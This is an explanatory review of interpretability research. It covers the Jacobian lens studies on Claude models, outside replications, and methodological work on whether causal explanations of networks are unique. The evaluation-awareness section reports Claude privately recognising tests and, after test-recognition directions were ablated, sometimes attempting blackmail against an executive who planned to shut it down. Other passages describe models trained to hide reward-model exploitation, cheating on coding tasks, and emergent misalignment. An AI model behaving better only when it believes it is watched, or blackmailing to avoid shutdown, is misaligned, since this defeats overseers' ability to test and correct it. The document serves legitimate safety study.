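Most of the evidence about commercial models such as Claude comes from the companies that build them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that make Claude more likely to use particular words. They then tested whether Claude also relies on them for reasoning it does not write down. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the key ones were repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The title alludes to a theory of human consciousness, but Anthropic acknowledges in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious.

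### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens multiplies an activation from the middle of a model by the unembedding matrix, as researchers do with a latent's decoder direction. It works well near the end of a model but less well earlier, where the same concept may have a different direction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by measuring how a small change in the earlier activation affects the last layer.

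On a single prompt, the derivative of the final-layer activation at token t′ with respect to the activation at layer ℓ and token t is a matrix, called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts and over every pair in which t′ is the same token as t or a later one:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation h from layer ℓ, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

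where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading. The rows of WJ_ℓ are the J-lens directions, one for each token.

Suppose h is (2, 1), and in the last layer the first coordinate promotes "web" and the second promotes "spider". If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "web" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 1. If the layers in between usually swap the two coordinates, then J_ℓh is (1, 2), and the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

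Unlike a linear probe, the J-lens needs no labelled examples and derives its directions from effects on the model's output. It has one direction for each token in the vocabulary and no others, so each direction already has a name, which the latents of a sparse autoencoder do not.

Another advantage of using derivatives is that they exclude dormant paths. In the toy model with the output 3a + ReLU(c − 5), the derivative with respect to c is zero on every ordinary input, so the lens would not pick up the path through c. But averaging can hide real effects. If a direction raises a word's logit on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest, its average effect is zero. The J-lens would probably miss much of what the copying latents studied by Hoang and colleagues do, because those latents support different words in different prompts.

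The vocabulary has more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be produced by adding non-negative amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. In Sonnet 4.5, the readings are meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. After that, they mostly show the next token.

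### Swapping Spanish for French

To test whether Claude uses what the J-lens detects, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of two J-lens directions an activation contains and swap the two amounts. If the directions are perpendicular and the activation has 5 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French", the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Because the swap reuses amounts already present, it is much gentler than fixing a latent at ten times its maximum.

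They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a recognisable language, and made such a swap at the tokens of the question about each passage. The model then said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Both kinds of answer followed the swap on essentially every trial. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

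"Spanish" appeared about equally often in the J-lens readings for all these tasks, so the lens alone could not show which tasks depended on it. The swap left the passage unchanged, so the model could still attend to the Spanish text when continuing it. The result shows that the continuation did not depend on the edited values, but J-space content at other tokens could still matter.

In a second experiment, Sonnet had to report the number of characters in a line of text. Changing the numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give the first letter of the number instead, the same edit changed its answer from F to S. The edit did not affect where the model broke its lines. The lens showed no numbers in that task, so the edit had little to exchange. The model must track line length in some other form when it only has to decide where to break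 a line.

### Steps that the model does not write down

J-lens directions are defined by their effect on the words a model outputs, so swapping two of them can, unsurprisingly, change the output. A swap is more informative when the answer changes to a third word that is correct for the swapped-in concept. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens reading included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

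On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction already contains some of "6" and the swap inserts the answer directly, because both swaps should then take effect in the same layers.

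To check whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the activation, Gurnee and colleagues built directions for the intermediate steps without the J-lens, using differences of means. They split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part on 90 questions:

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions | 60% |
| The J-space part of the difference of means | 61% |
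| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part made up only about 10 to 15% of the variance of these directions but had most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. The remainder's size is weaker evidence of its importance, because a difference of means can include incidental features of the prompts, which would add variance without affecting the answer.

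A model can also use the same representation for several purposes. Swapping Sonnet's representation of "France" for that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Failures were more common when the original concept had been weak in the J-lens reading, so the lens may not have found the direction the model was using.

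### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the words the model was most likely to say next, since removing those could have suppressed the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Ordinary text prediction declined much less.

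The ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a passage. The ablated model wrote worse summaries, translations and sonnets than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On mathematical word problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

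Even if any kind of damage hurts difficult tasks more, that doesn't explain why performance on the exam questions held up. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and automatic processing does not. They concede that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, so calling the unaffected tasks "automatic" describes the result more than it explains it.

### What the lens misses

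Many concepts take more than one token to express. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The lens shows it as two separate words, which the researcher has to put together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a reading of "photo" might refer to photography or be the first part of "photoperiodism", organisms' response to day length.

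The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear, but the list doesn't show what has eight legs. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise. They also don't know whether the first third of the model lacks such content or the averaged linear map cannot read it in layers so far from the output.

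Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the mathematics of this linear approximation in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They conclude that the J-lens mainly reads a small number of concepts that the model is likely to express soon, which would make it less suitable for finding plans that affect the output much later. They propose a modified version that they report is significantly better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

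### A replication on an open model

Anthropic sent Neel Nanda an advance draft and published his response in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use, and that the J-lens finds an approximation of it. With two researchers he supervises, he repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B:

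| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model has silently chosen | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a text | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts | Worked |
| Identifying the intended word behind a typo | Worked |
| Changing an intermediate step in a two-step question | Swapping the answer worked better |
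| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda says he replicated the core claims. The table supports this for reading concepts and for some of the interventions, but barely for multi-step reasoning, which provides the most important evidence in Claude. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy because they used pairs with closely related directions, such as France and Paris. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", swapping France for another country changes the capital without a second step of reasoning. Qwen is also a weaker model, and Nanda says experimenter error may explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic.

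The post *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports another failure. GPT-2 is a 2019 model far smaller than Claude. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the J-space depends on a model's size. More replications should follow, because the method takes little compute. Nanda's team used 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) reproduces a small example on an open model.

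Nanda's team also found that, on ambiguous sentences, the J-lens often showed single Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary for phrases such as "what does this mean". Given the prompt "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun. In this example, which the team selected, steering against these tokens made it praise the nutritional value of eggs instead. The effect also appeared across several prompts, but simply ablating the tokens' directions was largely ineffective. The directions can therefore affect how Qwen handles a pun, but the ablation result gives little reason to think that Qwen depends on them.

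### Signs that Claude recognises a test

Developers test models for harmful behaviour before releasing them, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic measured signs of this awareness that Claude Mythos Preview did not express in words, and published the results in the model's 2026 system card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 includes similar analyses of that model's internals.

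*Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the Mythos card, gives these figures for turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests:

| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| In the written output only | 0.8% |
| Both internal and written | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs were therefore about six times as common as written ones. But the internal measurements missed nearly three quarters of the turns in which the model wrote that it might be facing a test (0.8 of 1.1 percentage points), so the 6.5% is better read as a rough estimate than as a count.

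*Section 4a*, another part of the summary, reports private suspicion of a test in about 29% of transcripts. This is consistent with the lower figure, because if each turn independently had a 6.8% chance of showing such signs, about 30% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one.

Anthropic's methods include an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to turn a single activation into a short description. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the descriptions may contain fabricated details, but Anthropic treats repeated mentions of a concept at different tokens as solid evidence. Repetition helps rule out random errors, but it helps less if the descriptions reflect the general topic, because neighbouring activations share context and could produce the same error.

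These measurements show only correlations, but Anthropic also intervened by inhibiting such representations in Mythos Preview. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Sonnet 4.5. In their scenario, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Claude had written anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

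The researchers ablated the J-lens directions for "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and other words associated with tests. Claude then wrote that it was facing a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from 0. The model still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds.

Nanda considers this result confounded. The edit makes the model less likely to write "this is a test", and leaving those words out may change the rest of its reasoning. Whether the model attempts blackmail could then depend on what it writes rather than on whether it silently recognizes the test. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model attempted no blackmail even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If those runs had carried the same 7% risk as the edited ones, the chance of seeing no blackmail would have been about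 2%. That calculation treats the runs as independent, although they came from only six prompts.

Anthropic had already released Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so the experiment could not affect the decision to release it. It is unclear whether the Mythos measurements affected any decision about that model. For now, the clearest practical use of these methods is suggesting what to investigate. In one audit, Opus 4.5 ignored a set of invented search results without explanation, and the J-lens showed "fake" and "injection" while the model was reading them. Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation himself. He plans to try the lens on Gemini, but expects many false positives. He notes that in tests with an automated auditor, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders in some settings but much worse at explaining reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is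 scored.

### Models with known faults

Researchers can judge a lens more easily when they already know what is wrong with a model. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readings even on unrelated questions, but never in a comparison model's. Neither word appeared in the logit lens readings.

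They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then begun to misbehave in other ways. On ordinary coding requests, its readings included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". But these words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating and before it went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so they may partly reflect what it had read rather than an intention to deceive. Nanda raises a similar concern, that this sort of training can make a model constantly represent the narrow subject it was trained on. Both findings are associational.

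Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow fault leads it to misbehave more generally. In 2025 OpenAI researchers studied this in GPT-4o, which was then in use in ChatGPT. They trained copies of the model on faulty material such as insecure code and compared the activity of a sparse autoencoder's latents before and after training. Several latents that seemed to represent badly behaved personas became more active.

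Raising one of these latents, which the researchers called the toxic persona latent, made the original model give malicious answers. Lowering it in the retrained copies made such answers rarer. As with persona vectors, these interventions are evidence that changing the latent can control the model's behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it to produce that behaviour. OpenAI ran the experiments, and outsiders could not repeat them on GPT-4o's internals. The researchers had made the copies misbehave on purpose, so the results did not decide what happened to a product, but they suggest a warning sign that developers could watch for during training. The researchers also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

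Gurnee and colleagues went a step further and used their theory to design a training method. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. If silent reasoning uses the same directions as speech, this should change how the model behaves even when nobody asks it to reflect. They then compared the original and trained models on two tests, where a higher score means more dishonesty, and ablated ethics-related J-lens directions in both:

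| Test | Original | Trained | Original, after ablation | Trained, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a software bug that the agent had faked | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Playing a role with a hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the ablation removed most of the improvement without affecting the original model, which is good evidence that the training worked largely through these directions. The second result is weaker because the ablation made the original model more dishonest too, and the gap between the models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Nanda's objection to the blackmail experiment may also apply here, since removing words such as "honest" could directly change what the model writes. He likes the training method but doesn't regard its success as much evidence for the J-lens, because other theories could have led to the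 same training.

### Emotion vectors

Anthropic researchers have also looked for vectors that represent emotions. *White-Box Interpretability* describes how they did this for Mythos Preview, by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters experiencing different emotions. Adding vectors for positive emotions increased the model's destructive actions, while adding vectors for negative emotions reduced them.

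The vectors' names come from the stories, so we can't tell from them how the vectors affect an agent at work. Perhaps fear and worry appear alongside caution in the stories, so adding their vectors makes the model more careful. Testing this would require separate vectors for caution and for unpleasant feelings.

The steering results come from intervening on the model, but Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it is unclear whether the results changed how it trained or released the model.

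Anthropic also uses emotion probes in the welfare section of the Mythos card. These readings are only associational, and they are also hard to interpret. A 2026 study by Sofroniew and others at Anthropic, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. If a user writes a desperate message, a high reading for desperation may only show that the model is representing the user's emotion.

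## Can experiments single out one explanation?

The result of an intervention, like the reading of an emotion probe, can fit more than one account of what happens inside a model.

Joshi and colleagues describe the problem with three terms from statistics. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in the refusal rate when a certain activation takes a certain value. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available observations and interventions cannot distinguish. An answer is identifiable up to an equivalence class if the evidence shows which class contains the correct hypothesis, but not which hypothesis it is. The remaining ambiguity is harmless when the hypotheses in a class differ only in their labels, but a class can also contain quite different algorithms.

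### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two inputs, A and B, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. An exclusion algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs `(A or B) and not (A and B)`. A two-case algorithm checks separately whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, then outputs `(A and not B) or (B and not A)`.

| A, B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Output |
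|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms agree on all four inputs, so outputs alone can never show which one a network uses. A swap inside the network can. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but replaces one internal value with its value from a run on (1, 1). Both inputs normally give 0. In the two-case algorithm, the intermediate values are 0 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing. In the exclusion algorithm, the result depends on which value the researcher copies:

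| What the edited location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| A or B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |
| Both of these values | 0 |
| Either value from the two-case algorithm | 0 |

An output of 1 is evidence for the exclusion algorithm. An output of 0 fits the two-case algorithm, but it also fits the exclusion algorithm if the researcher copied the wrong value or copied too much.

The test assumes that the researcher can edit each intermediate value separately. Suppose a network runs the exclusion algorithm but stores the sum of "A or B" and "A and B" in one neuron and their difference in another. The neurons are 0 and 0 on input (0, 0), and 2 and 0 on (1, 1). Copying the sum from one run to the other changes both intermediate values, and copying the difference changes nothing, so the output is 0 each time. To change "A or B" alone, the researcher has to set both neurons to 1. A researcher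 who swapped only single neurons would wrongly favour the two-case algorithm. Searching over combinations of neurons avoids this mistake, but a wide enough search may also find a combination that gives the expected output for some other reason.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to check every explanation of certain kinds. One network computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

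They first looked for circuits that still gave every correct answer with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found about 536 per circuit on average. A single neuron can have several readings because researchers have to choose which of its values count as true. For example, a neuron that computes A + B takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It represents "A or B" if anything above 0.5 counts as true, but "A and B" if only values above 1.5 count.

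Méloux and colleagues also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate values in swap tests. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Both algorithms can match despite the swap from (1, 1) into (0, 0), because the search can assign each algorithm to different neurons and choose again which values count as true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that a network can match a given algorithm in more than one way.

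The circuit counts probably overstate how much the explanations conflict. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection, and a network may contain two working copies of a computation, in which case both circuits are correct. But explanations do conflict when they propose different algorithms and both pass the same test perfectly.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once had the opposite effect, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so it is hard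 to predict how many explanations would fit one.

Keeping only the simplest explanations also left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that would also require researchers to show why the parts their explanation leaves out do not matter.

### When the map does the algorithm's work

To look for "A or B" in combinations of neurons, a researcher needs a function, called an alignment map, that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. In a swap test, the researcher uses the map to convert an activation into new coordinates, replaces one coordinate with its value from another run, and uses the inverse map to convert the result back into an activation.

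Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that some map will then make any algorithm for a task fit any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct
- every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it
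- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task.

The map can work roughly like a lookup table. No two inputs share an activation, so the map can recover the exact input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After the swap, the inverse map can send the new combination of variables to an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The network contributes little more than a suitable activation for each output.

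The assumption that inputs stay distinct excludes some simple networks. If a hidden layer holds only the two values of the two-case algorithm, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce the activation (0, 0), so no map can recover "A or B" from it. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely keep their inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding.

They also trained such maps on language models. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With an eight-layer non-linear map, the results of swaps in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched the algorithm's predictions almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began. The model only started to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, so the match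 can't be evidence that it had learned the algorithm.

In a small network that compared vectors, however, the match with one algorithm stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was not powerful enough. The maps for the name task worked on new sentences but failed on new names. Researchers can therefore check a map by testing it on new names, since one that works only for the names it was trained on has probably memorised something about them.

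### Do linear maps solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but can't act as an arbitrary lookup table. In the name task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability at the task, which is how a meaningful test should behave. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the same view but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

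The restriction also assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do this. This supports the restriction, but researchers who search mainly with linear maps would be unlikely to find an exception.

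Researchers can also find linear maps for variables that the model does not have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no model of English should follow: masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They still found a linear map for Pythia 1B under which swapping the subject's gender strongly affected the verb's number.

A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, let n be −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and suppose the verb depends only on n. In the coordinates (g, n), "the man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). A researcher picks a linear map to the new coordinates (g, n − g), where "the man" is (−1, 0). Swapping in g from "the woman" gives (1, 0). Converting back to (g, n) gives (1, 1), because n has to rise with g to keep n − g at zero. The model now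 predicts "are", although both subjects were singular and gender doesn't affect its choice of verb.

The edited activation, (1, 1), is the one that "the women" would produce, so checking whether the edit stayed within the natural range would not reveal the error. The edit also works through the model's normal pathway for number, unlike the earlier example of France and Italy, which involved a dormant pathway.

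Finding the gender rule does no harm, because nobody would propose it. *Parasite Features* reports a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a one to the tens. Since 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, copying this variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not reliably reproduce such effects, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

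Yet removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. Later layers may have compensated, so this does not prove that the dimensions were unused. But the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, and similar maps could make the carry add amounts other than ten. Together, these results suggest that the map had combined two unrelated directions. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the corresponding directions were not at right angles.

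### Asking where a match holds

An average score can hide the fact that an explanation works on some inputs but fails on others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute (X and Y) or Z, where X, Y and Z are simple comparisons between parts of the prompt. The same function can be written as (X or Z) and (Y or Z), so again we can't tell from the outputs which formula the model uses.

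Swaps at one location matched the final answer about 78% of the time, but a location that holds the wrong variable could produce a match this good. If X, Y and Z are independent and each is true half the time, a location that holds only Z would match the final answer on 81% of random swaps.

Li and colleagues then looked for groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs passed the swap test in both directions. One group consisted mostly of inputs on which "X and Y" was false, so the answer was Z. This suggested that "X and Y" was a separate variable, which they then located elsewhere in the network. They found X by repeating the procedure. The result favours (X and Y) or Z over the other formula, and a failed search for "X or Z" would strengthen the case. The search relies on linear maps, so it could join unrelated directions, as the map for carrying did.

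Evidence can sometimes identify a group of coordinates without fixing the meaning of any one of them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that if each concept occupies its own block of coordinates, reversible changes within a block always preserve the causal interpretation, as long as researchers update the match between blocks and concepts. Changes that mix blocks can destroy it, as replacing the values of "A or B" and "A and B" with their sum and difference did. The theorem assumes that the blocks are already known, and the paper's experiment is small and artificial. Still, the theorem gives researchers a reason to make claims about a whole group of latents when an autoencoder has split one concept among them.

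### What a causal claim should state

Which explanations pass a test depends on the interventions and maps the researcher allows. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the estimand and interventions for every causal claim, along with the equivalence class of explanations still consistent with the evidence.

If an autoencoder only had to reconstruct activations, one could mix its latents together and undo the mixing in the decoder without changing the reconstruction error. A label such as "speech" or "music" would then not belong to any particular latent. The sparsity penalty rules out many such mixtures but does not guarantee a single answer, which fits the finding that dictionaries change with the random seed. More varied data can help. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training examples, an autoencoder has no basis for separating them. If each sometimes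 changes without the other, some methods can provably separate them under further assumptions.

How much a researcher needs to identify depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that any reversible linear mixture of the coordinates is enough for a classifier, while steering requires the right block of coordinates and editing a piece of knowledge may require the individual coordinates.

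A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". The study treats these as possibly making counterfactual claims, but the paper notes that they may only be a convention of the field.

Counterfactual claims are the hardest to support because they depend on what one holds fixed. In the earlier example of self-repair, ablating an attention head lowers the logit of "Paris" by only 1.5, because a later MLP compensates. If the researcher holds the MLP at its original value, the logit falls by 4. Both measurements are correct, but the claim "the model said Paris because of this head" doesn't specify whether the MLP is held fixed. Answering counterfactual questions requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues consider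 controlled supervision necessary for verifying most of the answers. This could be data in which researchers have changed a single concept and kept the others constant.

Lin and Liu (2026) propose in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers state in a paper's abstract whether they are making a causal claim, and name the strategy that supports it. They should then number their assumptions, say how each could fail a test, and explain what would follow if it did. For example, one assumption in activation patching is that the patch doesn't work through a dormant pathway.

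Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on such assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result does not show how common these sections are in the field. More seriously, the two people who assessed the papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. In a separate audit, one person searched the main text of ten papers and also found no such section, but six of the ten discussed their assumptions in part. The audits are therefore better evidence that the field lacks a standard format for stating assumptions than that researchers ignore them.

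Lin and Liu also found that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it. The count depends on how they resolved disagreements between the two assessors.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One can reply that an explanation is good enough if it predicts a model's behaviour and lets people change it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues used this argument, among others, to defend their search method against the charge that it produces illusions. Méloux and colleagues take the reply seriously and compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but predict the same results, and physicists can use both.

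Interpretability also has practical successes that did not depend on proving that only one explanation fits. Joshi and colleagues mention that concepts extracted from a model helped chess grandmasters improve. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability would judge a method by results like these. Lin and Liu acknowledge that formal requirements could also come too early for a young field or turn into boilerplate.

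The comparison with mechanics works only when the competing explanations predict the same result for every experiment that matters, and the exclusive-or algorithms do not. If a network uses the exclusion algorithm, a developer can turn exclusive-or into an ordinary "or" by fixing "A and B" at 0. The same change would fail in a network that uses the two-case algorithm, because that algorithm never computes "A and B".

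Joshi and colleagues object to proxy tasks for the same reason, because explanations that predict the same results on a test may predict different results under new conditions. A developer who uses a steering vector only in conditions they have already tested may not need to choose between explanations. But someone who expects a probe to catch a new kind of jailbreak needs to know whether the remaining explanations predict the same result for it.

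### A well-stated claim about one latent

A well-stated claim about Che and Li's latent for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B would start with the estimand. The experiment compares matched questions about known and unknown entities, and gives the latent in one question its value from the other. The estimand is the share of the difference in abstention between the two questions that this change reproduces. The claim would also name the layer, the autoencoder, the edited tokens and the method of writing in the new value, then give the estimate of 12% and its wide interval. "The model uses this latent to decide when to abstain" leaves out the size of the effect, the way it was measured and the questions used.

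Editing a sparse autoencoder latent can leave several explanations of how later components use it equally plausible. Changing the latent's value moves the activation along its decoder direction, d. If a later component reads the activation by projecting it onto weights r, its response to the edit depends only on r · d. With d = (1, 0), a component with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (1, 5) respond identically, although the second is much more sensitive to the other coordinate. Editing the activation along (0, 1) as well would distinguish them. Without that second edit, the evidence shows the effect of moving along d, but not that later layers read this latent in particular.

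Finally, researchers would list the claim's assumptions and what would count against them. One assumption is that later layers do not compensate for the edit, which they can check with the usual test for self-repair. Another is that the matched questions differ mainly in how familiar the entity is. Using two names for the same thing, as Che and Li did with the video game, tests this more strictly. The claim would also cover only films, songs, cities and basketball players until someone tested other kinds of entity.
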